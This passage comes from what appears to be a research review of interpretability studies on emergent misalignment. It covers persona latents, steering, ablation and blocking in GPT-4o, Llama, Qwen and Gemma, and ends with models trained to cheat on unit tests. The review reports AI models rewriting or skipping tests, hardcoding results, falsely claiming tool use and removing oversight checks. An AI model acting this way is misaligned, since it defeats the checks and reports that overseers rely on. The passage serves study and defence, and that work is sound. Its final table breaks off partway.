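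Adding the toxic persona latent causes misalignment, and subtracting it reduces misalignment. Many of the latents whose activation fell during training restore good behavior when added back, but cause little misalignment when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. Dupré la Tour therefore describes these latents as protective features, and the persona latents as drivers of misalignment. On this view, losing the assistant persona removes some protection against a malicious persona but does not by itself make a model malicious.

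He added a fixed amount of the latent rather than the amount that training had removed. A strong push toward plain, practical advice might suppress misalignment whether or not the loss of that latent had contributed to it. Adding back only the missing amount would better test whether the loss contributed. A search for features shared by hacking and wider misbehavior should still cover decreases as well as increases, since both behaviors could follow from the loss of the same protective feature.

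### Replications in open models

Outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's activations, so replications have used smaller open models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They had begun before OpenAI published, and their method differs from OpenAI's. They trained their SAEs, with 131,072 latents each, on the chat models and included chat transcripts and a little misaligned text in the training data. They also read activations only at the last token before the model's answer, and looked for latents whose directions resembled the average shift in activations between the original and fine-tuned models.

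They nevertheless found similar features. In Llama, one latent activates on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, another on psychological manipulation, and another on "AntiGPT" prompts, which tell the model to do the opposite of what it normally would. Qwen has latents for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains. Ablating ten such latents at one layer of each model considerably reduced misaligned answers without making the answers incoherent, but some misalignment remained.

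Each of these latents accounted for only a small part of what training had changed. Of the ten in Qwen, a sarcasm latent matched the average shift most closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.141. Its direction therefore accounts for about 2% of the shift's squared length (0.141²). The rest may include other causes of misalignment, but it also includes everything else the model learned from medical advice.

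Many of the same latents also rose after training on good medical advice, so bad data cannot explain the whole rise. The increase was smaller than after bad advice, but still larger than Arditi and Chen expected. They tentatively guess that chat training suppresses these features so strongly that almost any further training lets them recover a little.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this by comparing each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. They studied Llama, Qwen and two of Google's Gemma models, using medical, legal and security advice and the 44 prompts from the OpenAI study. In each field they took the 200 latents that had risen most, then picked about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as those about jailbreaks, deception or mockery. They then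 steered the well-behaved models with these latents, under the same 10% limit on incoherence.

| Model | Latents steered | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rates after training on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

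The 62% came from a latent that activates on requests to become an uncensored or evil assistant, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. Subtracting it from the misaligned Gemma 3 models cut misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% after medical training, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% after legal training. In GPT-4o, the same latents could both cause misalignment and remove it. The latents best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can produce a behavior is evidently not always the one responsible for it after training.

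The finding about protective features was better supported. Adding back a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment in the medically trained Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%. Latents for safety warnings in Qwen and polite uncertainty in Gemma 2 had similar effects.

Three of the four Llama latents that caused misalignment, and one of Qwen's, were among those that Arditi and Chen had reported. The two results are not fully independent, because Vetter and colleagues used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had released. The choice of random seed does not seem to change the top latents much. When Arditi and Chen repeated their fine-tuning with three seeds, 145 of Llama's top 200 latents appeared every time, including all ten they had singled out. For Qwen, 158 appeared every time, but these included only five of the ten singled out.

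Vetter and colleagues also tested how well a rise in activation indicates that a latent can cause misalignment. They steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with latents drawn at random from the same top 200. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, with average best rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents picked by description. A latent's position in the ranking didn't predict its effect either. The ranking reduced the number of candidates, but finding effective latents depended largely on choosing among them by description. However, anyone picking latents by name would probably have passed over GPT-4o's "miscellaneous fiction" latent, which does affect misalignment.

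The researchers next looked for text that might have created these features. They ran a million web pages through the models and, for each of 23 latents, collected the 1,000 pages that activated it most. Many of the pages described fictional villains or coercive relationships, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on those pages raised the matching latent's activation in 21 of the 23 cases but did not reliably make the models misaligned. For three of the latents, the researchers turned the best pages into cleaned-up questions and answers. Even then, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

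Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes produced 10.8% misalignment with 5% incoherence. Similar pairs based on randomly chosen pages also caused some misalignment, though less. The form of the training data therefore matters as well as its subject, and controls for a model trained on machine-written hacks should also be machine-written. The experiment with raw pages also shows directly that training can raise a persona feature without producing the associated behavior.

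### Choosing latents by attribution

Ranking latents by activation can mislead because two latents can rise together when only one of them matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two quantities always have the same value but the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly in any collection of ordinary text, but changing it on its own does nothing. The paper proves more generally that no amount of data on naturally occurring activations and outputs can reveal the effect of pushing the activations in a direction they never take on their own.

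Researchers with access to a model's weights can calculate how sensitive its output is to a change in a latent's activation. Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use this sensitivity to choose latents. They start from a prompt that the same model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well. For each latent, they estimate how much less likely the bad answer would become if they fixed the latent's activation at its average.

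Let L be the loss on the bad answer, which rises as that answer becomes less likely. Let a be the activations at one token of the prompt, ā the average activations over many prompts, and d the latent's direction. Fixing the reading at its average moves it from a·d to ā·d, a change of −(a − ā)·d. The gradient g contains the rate at which L changes with each entry of a, so g·d is the rate of change along d. If that rate stays roughly constant over the move, the change in loss is the rate times the distance:

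δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

A large positive δ means that the latent is more active than usual and that this extra activity makes the bad answer more likely.

The toy dictionary's two directions are d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose a = (2, 6), ā = (4, 2) and the gradient for the bad answer is g = (−0.3, −0.4).

| Quantity | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at this token, a·d | 6 | 2 |
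| Average reading, ā·d | 4 | −2 |
| Excess over average, (a − ā)·d | 2 | 4 |
| Sensitivity of the loss, g·d | −0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution, δ | 1.0 | 0 |

The second latent has zero attribution because the loss does not depend on it, but a ranking by excess activity would put it first because it is further above its average. Returning the first latent to its average would raise the loss by about 1, which cuts the probability of the bad answer to about 37% of what it was (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37).

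Some latents make any answer to the prompt more likely, whether good or bad. To filter these out, Dupré la Tour and Mossing repeat the calculation for the good answer and subtract the result from the bad answer's attribution. If the gradient for the good answer is (0.06, 0.08), the first latent's sensitivity is 0.1 and its attribution is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2. The difference is 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2, so the latent makes the bad answer more likely and the good one slightly less likely. They average these differences over tokens and over many pairs of answers. The method takes little compute because the same gradient is used for every latent, while measuring the ablations directly would take a separate run for each of about two million latents.

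Dupré la Tour and Mossing tested attribution on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation between this model and an aligned one, then steered with both sets. The set chosen by attribution contained more latents that changed misalignment in either direction, and its average effect was larger. This is expected, because attribution estimates a latent's effect on the answer, while a difference in activation shows only that the latent's activity changed. They expect the gap to widen after broader training, where more of the changes are unrelated to the behavior being studied.

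Guo and colleagues tested the same idea on ordinary tasks, such as recalling capitals and subtracting numbers, in four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. When ablating a single latent had any effect, gradient estimates correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how the latent varied with the output were correct in 17% to 35% of cases.

The estimate is reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed a latent by about its highest natural activation, the estimate stayed close to the measured effect. At five times that amount, the estimate was off by more than half for most latents. Steering meant to change a model's whole character may well fall outside the reliable range. Dupré la Tour and Mossing therefore use attribution only to list candidate latents, then steer with each one and grade the answers.

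### One latent that drives two behaviors

Dupré la Tour and Mossing also studied a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They compared 148 pairs of appropriate and inappropriate answers. The latent with the largest difference in attribution was also the one that had ranked first for broad misalignment.

When they steered aligned models with this latent, which they called "provocative", misalignment increased by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increase in each from any latent on either list. The 53% must be in percentage points, because the model they steered had shown no misalignment beforehand. The latent activates on long, heated political writing, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "screaming". Steering with it produces inflammatory answers, often with violent rhetoric.

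This example shows what a shared feature could look like. The method selected the same latent for two behaviors that have little in common on the surface, without looking for an overlap, and adding that latent increased both. A shared feature also need not represent anything like malice, since a tendency to be dramatic may contribute both to answers that urge a crime and to answers that lavishly agree with a user's delusion.

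But the two behaviors came from different models, so the result does not show that training a model in one causes the other. For reward hacking, a closer equivalent would be to compare hacks with honest solutions, and lies with honest answers, in the same model. If one latent ranked near the top in both comparisons, and subtracting it reduced both behaviors, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

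### What the comparison requires

Both methods start from a behavior that someone has already noticed. Model diffing requires prompts that elicit the behavior and a grader that can recognize it, and attribution requires examples of the model behaving both well and badly. Wang and colleagues tried to relax this requirement by ranking latents on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, high enough that a researcher reading down the list would have found them. But two of the ten causal latents fell out of the top 1,000. Without a test of misbehavior, researchers also can't measure whether steering a latent changes it, so their only evidence that the latent matters would be a suspicious name.

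The search is also easier when fine-tuning is brief and narrow. If a model is trained on only a few thousand examples of bad advice, the shift toward bad behavior is likely to be among the largest changes. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks also changes how a model plans, writes code and uses tools, and those changes may fill the top of the ranking. Attribution is less affected by this problem because it does not need a second model.

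The kind of fine-tuning may matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5 with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, moved its activations toward a misalignment persona, while training all the weights moved them away from it. Wang's team trained all of GPT-4o's weights and saw the toxic persona latent rise, so the pattern in Qwen is not universal. But a latent that doesn't rise under one training method may rise under another.

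Finally, a fixed dictionary can describe a changed model only in terms of directions the dictionary already contains. If training creates a new feature, the SAE will miss it or spread it over several unrelated latents. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which uses latents to prevent misalignment during training, also keeps its dictionary frozen throughout. The text used to train the SAE can matter too. When Arditi and Chen compared four SAEs for Llama, the one trained only on web-style text yielded fewer features relevant to misalignment than those also trained on chats. They regard this as preliminary, and OpenAI's much larger SAE found such features without chat data. A simple precaution is to check how accurately the SAE reconstructs both models' activations. If its error is much larger on the hacking-trained model, the dictionary no longer fits.

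A crosscoder is another way to compare the models. It is a dictionary that learns from both models at once and gives each latent a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction is much longer in one model, the latent belongs mainly to that model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts this approach to narrow fine-tuning, where the differences are small and easy to miss. In models trained on bad advice, it repeatedly found two latents that the original and fine-tuned models did not share. One controlled misalignment and the other affected refusals. Adding the misalignment latent's direction strongly misaligned the original model, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect.

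## Testing whether a feature causes behavior

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, adding the misalignment direction caused misalignment more effectively than subtracting it removed misalignment. This can happen because adding a feature tests whether it can produce a behavior, while subtracting it tests whether the behavior depends on that feature.

### Three causal claims

The easiest claim to test is that raising a feature is enough to produce a behavior. Researchers steer the feature up in the original model or the control, where the behavior is rare, and see whether the behavior appears. If it does, they know the feature can cause the behavior, but not whether training produced the behavior through that feature.

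Another claim is that the feature is necessary for the behavior. Testing this requires a model that already shows the behavior, so researchers ablate the feature in the hacking-trained model and measure how much of the behavior remains.

A feature can explain how hacking spreads into sabotage only if training changed the feature and that change altered the behavior. Ablation alone can't show this. For example, removing a feature that recognizes Python code would probably stop a model from editing test files, but the model may have recognized Python just as well before it learned to hack.

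To isolate what training changed, researchers can run the hacking-trained model and the control on the same text and give the hacking-trained model the control's reading at each token. If h_c stands for the control's activations at that token, the swap is

h → h − (h·d)d + (h_c·d)d

This works like fixing a reading at its average, with the control's reading in place of m. Everything else in the activations stays as training left it. If R is how often the model shows the behavior, the share of the training effect that passes through the feature is

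share = (R_hacking-trained − R_after swap) / (R_hacking-trained − R_control)

For the Python feature, the two readings are nearly equal, so the swap does almost nothing and the share is close to zero.

| Claim | Intervention | Model | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the feature is enough | Steer it up | Original or control | The behavior appears |
| The behavior needs the feature | Ablate it | Hacking-trained | The behavior becomes rarer |
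| The feature carries the effect of training | Swap in the control's readings | Hacking-trained | The rate moves toward the control's |

Researchers can also suppress a feature during training to test whether the behavior develops without it. The result is harder to interpret than that of a swap in a finished model, because a model still in training can learn the same behavior another way.

### An invented example

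Suppose a model trained to hack commits sabotage in 30% of attempts and hacks in 60%, and ablating one feature lowers these rates to 10% and 57%. Each rate comes from 500 attempts, and all the numbers are invented.

| Model and intervention (invented numbers) | Sabotage | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2% | 4% |
| Hacking-trained | 30% | 60% |
| Hacking-trained, random direction ablated | 29% | 60% |
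| Hacking-trained, feature ablated | 10% | 57% |
| Hacking-trained, control's readings swapped in | 12% | 58% |

The ablation lowers sabotage by 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. It lowers hacking by 3 points, with a margin of about 6, so the true effect on hacking could be anywhere from a 9-point fall to a 3-point rise. This suggests that the feature is necessary for most of the sabotage but for little or none of the hacking.

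The swap similarly removes 18 of the 28 points (64%) that training added to sabotage, but only 2 of the 56 points (4%) that training added to hacking. The feature therefore accounts for most of the spread from hacking to sabotage, but almost none of the hacking itself.

Ablating the feature cut hacking only from 60% to 57%, much less than expected if the feature drove hacking and sabotage about equally. Sabotage fell by two-thirds, from 30% to 10%, and the same proportional drop would leave hacking at 20%. Rates need not fall in proportion, so a second estimate uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds of sabotage fell by 1.35, and the same drop would leave hacking at 28%.

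If ablating the feature doesn't reduce hacking, the feature could still have helped the model learn to hack. Reinforcement may since have made hacking so habitual that it no longer depends on the feature, and only an intervention during training could reveal this. An ablation could also weaken the tendency to hack considerably but barely change the hack rate if the model hacked in nearly 100% of attempts, as Jose and Stastny's did. Prompts on which the model sometimes doesn't hack are therefore better for measuring the effect.

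The drop in sabotage could also be misleading. If the ablation damaged the model's ability to plan several steps ahead, sabotage might become rarer simply because the model can no longer carry it out.

### Removing one direction from several models

The strongest tests of these claims again come from models trained on narrow harmful data rather than on reward hacks. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a single direction by subtracting average activations, then tested whether the misalignment depends on it. According to Nadaf, ablating this direction at every layer of one misaligned model cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while ablating it only at layer 24, where Soligo's team had found it, cut them to 4%.

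The same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other models, which Soligo's team had trained on different data with different LoRA settings. This is good evidence that the models' misalignment has a shared internal cause. But all of the models started from the same checkpoint, so they may have inherited the direction from it.

Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the similarity between models' directions also depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. The format of the data seems to explain part of this gap. When the researchers rewrote the same bad medical advice as code for a Qwen model, the new direction had a similarity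 of only 0.46 with the original medical one.

In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. This could happen because projection sets both positive and negative readings to zero. If the medical model's readings along the insecure-code direction were negative, on the side associated with good behavior, projection would have raised them to zero. Researchers should therefore check the sign of a reading before interpreting the effect of removing it.

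Nadaf's results show that one of the claims can hold for a feature without another holding. He extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, he compared the model's activations as it processed the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the directions could not come from differences in its wording.

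Nadaf found that adding these directions to the original model was enough to make it misaligned. As the amount added increased, misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. At the largest amount, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. However, projecting the directions out of the fine-tuned model after training removed only 36% of its misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%).

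One reason may be that Nadaf intervened at three layers, whereas Soligo's team got its largest effect by intervening at every layer. The fine-tuned model may also have other ways to produce misaligned answers. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Swapping in the original model's activations

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) come closer to testing whether part of a model carries the effect of training. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, rather than a feature. In three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on a different kind of harmful advice, they picked the five heads that did most to move activations toward a misalignment direction. They then replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's on the same text.

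| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the five heads removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in the finance and sports models. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where misalignment fell by 16 points. Only about 11 of those points are specific to these five heads, because replacing random heads also reduced misalignment. Answers did not become less coherent in any of the three models.

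The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and Haseeb and Tahir note that their misalignment direction may also capture style. An attention head also does many things at once, so replacing its whole output doesn't identify the feature responsible. For reward hacking, the replacement should come from a control model, because the original model also lacks everything else the hacking model learned in training.

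### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

In *BLOCK-EM*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu tested whether misalignment would develop if certain latents could not change. They began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy trained to give wrong financial advice. From the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most, they kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the misaligned copy.

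They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty:

L = L_fine-tuning + λ·L_block

For a latent that had risen with misalignment, L_block contains the term max(0, z − z_original)², where z is the latent's current strength and z_original is its strength in the original model on the same token. If the original strength is 4, a current strength of 6 adds a penalty of (6 − 4)² = 4, and a current strength of 3 adds none. For a latent that had fallen, the sign of the difference is reversed, so the term penalizes only strengths below the original. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight.

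Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of held-out prompts, compared with 0% for the original model. A λ of 1,000 lowered this to 21%. A λ of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. When the researchers trained only the layers up to the one where they applied the penalty, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

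Blocking the same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of training. Averaged over six domains, it cut misalignment by 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and the narrow trained behavior weakened by only about 4% in relative terms. This resembles the invented example, with wrong advice in place of hacking. Most of the spread from the narrow behavior to wider misalignment depended on the latents, but the model could learn the narrow behavior without raising them.

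Blocking latents chosen by their causal effect reduced misalignment more than blocking latents chosen in other ways. Blocking 20 random latents did not reduce it, and blocking the 20 whose activity had changed most reduced it only partly. Penalizing the causally chosen latents in the wrong direction also worked less well than penalizing them in the right one.

But the protection did not last. After two passes through the financial data at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to the held-out prompts were misaligned. The penalty was still close to zero, so the blocked latents had not become active again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

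- The latents might have changed their meaning, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right thing. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely.
- Later layers might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers.
- Training might have found other directions in the same layer. A new search did turn up further latents that could cause and reduce misalignment, and blocking these as well kept the rate lower.

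The third explanation fits best. When the researchers replaced the misaligned model's activations at the penalized layer with the original model's for every token it generated, misalignment fell to 0%. The later layers therefore can't produce the misbehavior without a signal from that layer. Because the replacement restored the entire layer, the experiment doesn't identify which directions carry the signal.

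The blocked latents therefore account for most of the effect of a short fine-tuning run, but longer training can produce misalignment without them. In studies of reward hacking, reinforcement learning may continue for much longer, so a feature that causes misbehavior to spread early in training may not be the one that sustains it later.

### How the training method changes the result

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt studied a persona direction in several Qwen2.5 models. To test whether the direction is enough to cause misalignment, they took it from one 32B model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83% on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small. The average covers three training runs and excludes a fourth because it had produced only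 one misaligned answer, too few to define a direction.

The test of whether a feature is necessary for the behavior showed a larger effect. In a 32B model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction over a band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random ablation left them near 22%. Ablating at all layers lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the model less coherent. Removing the persona direction found in a model trained on insecure code did not lower the rate, which agrees with what Li's team found in Olmo.

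The amount of misalignment depended on how many weights training could change. The rank of a LoRA adapter limits how complex a change it can make. Training on insecure code produced 10.4% misalignment at rank 1, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In a separate comparison, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced only 0.34%, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22%.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter can't easily learn the narrow coding habit on its own, so training lowers the loss in an easier way, by using an existing bad persona. With more weights available, the model can learn the habit directly. Bad medical advice may be so close to general misbehavior that learning it causes misalignment under either method. Full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, so this explanation can't apply unchanged to every model. Drake and Eberstadt suggest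 that insecure code may be closer to general misbehavior in GPT-4o, but they have no way to measure this.

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Misalignment roughly doubled, from 24.2% to 49.7% on average, even though the steering should have made the persona harder to learn. The rate rose by 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three training runs. Steering away from random directions left it at or below its usual level.

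They think training compensated for the steering. For example, suppose the training data favor a reading of 6 and steering subtracts 5 throughout training. The weights must then produce a reading of 11 to reach 6, and the extra 5 remains once the steering stops.

Projection leaves less room for such compensation because it resets the reading to zero, however far training raises it. Drake and Eberstadt used projection during LoRA training on insecure code, and misalignment fell. They conclude that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut to a task that doesn't look harmful, but can backfire when the data are openly harmful. Nadaf instead attributes the different results to the operation used. His own experiment partly supports this, since projection prevented misalignment even with openly bad advice. But Drake and Eberstadt's two experiments also differed in model size and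 training method, so neither explanation is well established.

Three studies held persona features down during training and also measured the narrow behavior.

| Study | Wider misbehavior | Narrow trained behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, projection | 27.7% → 0% | Disappeared |
| *BLOCK-EM*, penalty on latents | Fell by 93% | Fell by about 4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, projection | 1.6%, against 4.4% with a random direction | 8.0%, against 10.4% with a random direction |

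The last two suggest that a feature can cause narrow behavior to spread into wider misbehavior without causing the narrow behavior itself. In Nadaf's experiment, both the narrow behavior and the wider misbehavior disappeared, but he measured them with the same alignment score, so anything that raised the score in general would have made both seem to decrease. A study of reward hacking can avoid this problem by counting edits to the test files instead of asking a judge how aligned the model seems.

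### Controls for interventions

Any large push can change a model's behavior, so steering experiments need, at minimum, a random direction of equal length as a control. This control is weaker for ablation. In a model with 5,120 activations per token, a random direction accounts on average for 1/5,120 of their squared length, or about 0.02%, so ablating it removes almost nothing. A persona direction may account for much more, so a better control is an unrelated direction that accounts for about as much as the persona direction does. Drake and Eberstadt used a sentiment direction as an extra control for their transplant, and only 0.38% of the resulting answers were misaligned.

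The rate of misaligned answers can fall because a model has become incoherent. When Nadaf raised the steering strength beyond the range he had set, the overall rate dropped, but 87% of the answers that remained coherent were misaligned. A study should therefore report misalignment both among all answers and among coherent ones. If the two rates move in opposite directions, the intervention has probably damaged the model rather than corrected its behavior.

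A model can answer fluently and still have lost the ability to do its work. Coherence rose under Nadaf's projection, but he didn't test general ability. In a hacking study, the natural check is whether the model can still solve programming problems honestly and complete harmless tasks of the same length as the sabotage scenario.

The final test should use held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing the features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their latents on 44 prompts and tested them on 29 different ones. Strong blocking reduced misalignment somewhat less on the new prompts. The test should also use more than a handful of prompts, because otherwise an accident of wording could look like the effect of a feature. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the average score for evil answers varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

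A feature that matters in only one training run may be an accident of that run, so researchers should repeat the training with different random seeds and, ideally, search for the feature again each time. Sampling more answers from one model does not show what another run would produce. In their first run, Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning moved the model further from the persona on insecure code than on secure code, but over four runs the average difference was close to zero.

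The judge needs to assess advice separately from its tone, because steering toward a sarcastic or villainous persona can make harmless advice sound malicious, and ablating such a persona can make harmful advice sound polite. The judges in *BLOCK-EM* had a separate label for satire and absurdity, so that these answers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. A judge with this label may still miss harmful advice given in a friendly tone.

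A judge's agreement with human raters can be misleading when misbehavior is rare. Drake and Eberstadt's judge matched their own ratings on all 100 answers they checked, but if only a few percent of answers are misaligned, a sample of that size may contain only a few of them. Li's team found a correlation of only about 0.6 between their judge's scores and human ratings. A check on a judge should include plenty of misaligned answers, some of them polite, as well as harmless answers in an unpleasant tone. Where possible, it is better to score the model's actions, such as changing a file or sending a false report, so that its tone cannot affect the result.

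## The procedure applied to GPT-4o trained to cheat on unit tests

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reward hacking as the narrow behavior in one experiment. It is much smaller than their work on bad advice, but it includes most of the steps described so far.

### Two hacking-trained models and their controls

For the first pair, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic answers to programming tasks. The answers cheated by changing the unit tests, skipping them or hardcoding the expected results. The control was GPT-4o fine-tuned on answers without any attempt to cheat.

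The second pair came from earlier work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI. They used reinforcement learning to train a model in the o3-mini family, which reasons in writing before it answers. The grader did not detect when the model modified the unit tests, and by the end of training the model hacked about 80% of the time. The control model, trained on the same kinds of tasks for the same number of steps but with a stricter grader, almost never tried to hack.

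The o3-mini pair is the cleaner comparison, because the two models differ only in the grader and the hacking model found the exploit during training. But the researchers examined the internals of only the GPT-4o pair, where the hacking was much weaker.

| Measure | GPT-4o, hacking | GPT-4o, control | o3-mini, hacking | o3-mini, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to cheat | 12.4% | 0.0% | about 80% | near 0% |
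| Main misalignment test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool deception | 17.8% | 6.6% | 27.1% | 17.3% |
| Oversight sabotage | 45.7% | 22.9% | 32.8% | 10.4% |
| Invented facts | 8.3% | 4.3% | 65.8% | 63.4% |

The cheating rates for the GPT-4o and o3-mini pairs are not comparable, because GPT-4o's come from a separate programming evaluation that rewards cheating, while o3-mini's come from its own training.

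### No open malice, but more deception and sabotage

The main misalignment test uses 44 general prompts and a grader that checks for malice. All four models scored zero, even the o3-mini that hacked most of the time. Both kinds of model can fail this test. GPT-4o did so after training on bad advice or insecure code, and o3-mini became misaligned in several domains when reinforcement learning rewarded insecure code or wrong advice. So the zeros are evidence about this kind of hacking, and not just about how hard the models are to misalign.

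Wang and colleagues suspected that hacking might spread in subtler ways, and they added three tests of deceptive behavior. The tool deception test counts how often the model confidently answers questions that call for a tool it does not have. Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a research organization, had noticed this behavior in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. They guessed that it came partly from reward hacking and partly from reinforcement learning that scores only the final result.

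The o3-mini pair helps to separate those two explanations. Both models went through reinforcement learning on the same kinds of tasks, but tool deception rose during training in the hacking model and fell in the control. In this setting, the weak grader mattered, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks did not raise tool deception by itself. Oversight sabotage followed the same pattern. Because the control improved, the final gaps of about 10 and 22 points are larger than the increases that hacking produced.

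In the oversight sabotage test, the model pursues an objective that conflicts with a safety mechanism it can remove. For example, it may be improving the efficiency of the software that runs it, and can do so by taking out safety checks. This is more serious than editing a unit test, but in both cases the model gets rid of a check that stands in the way of a better result. The increase could therefore be the trained habit carried over to a new setting. The control GPT-4o also removed oversight in 22.9% of cases, so a high score does not require hostility toward humans.

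The test of invented facts is the least like hacking, because its questions are about events after the model's training data ends and there is no check to defeat. The GPT-4o model trained to hack invented answers about twice as often as its control, while both o3-mini models did so about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also found that models invent more answers after any fine-tuning, harmless or not, so only the comparison with the control is informative.

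The evidence is stronger for some of the three increases in GPT-4o than for others. Wang and colleagues do not state how many answers they used to calculate each score. Detecting gaps of these sizes with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would require about 65 answers per model for sabotage, 130 for tool deception and 575 for invented facts. The sabotage result is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was very small. The difference in invented facts could easily be noise if the test had only a few dozen questions.

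### Latents that changed in the hacking GPT-4o

The toxic persona latent was more active in the hacking GPT-4o than in its control, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code. The researchers measured it on the 44 general prompts, where neither the hacking model nor its control gave a misaligned answer. These prompts have nothing to do with test files, so training on hacks had changed how the model processes ordinary questions, not just text about cheating.

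Fine-tuning does not always make the toxic persona latent more active. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on human-written code, mathematics and answers to questions, some of the models became incoherent and gave a number of misaligned answers, but the latent stayed fairly inactive.

They then searched for other latents using the ranking and steering procedure from the main study, but they took the prompts from the three deception tests and considered only the top 100 latents instead of 1,000. Six of the ten latents that best controlled misalignment in the main study ranked below 100th, so the shorter list may well have left out latents that matter. The search also looked for latents that were active after training on hacks, so it would have missed a weakened protective feature such as the assistant persona latent.

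Two of the 100 stood out in steering experiments:

- **Deception:** this latent is highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another or deceives them. Of the candidates, it was the second-best at raising tool deception.
- **Description of crimes:** this latent was the best at raising oversight sabotage.

The researchers do not name the latent that raised tool deception the most. Its description may have no obvious link to lying, in which case the name "deception" makes the result look neater than it is. They also appear to have picked the two latents by their scores on the same tests they used to report the effects, which probably exaggerates those effects.

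### Steering toward the three latents

Next, they steered the original GPT-4o toward the two new latents and toward the toxic persona latent, and measured all three behaviors each time.

| Latent added to the original GPT-4o | Tool deception | Oversight sabotage | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Rose | Rose | Rose |
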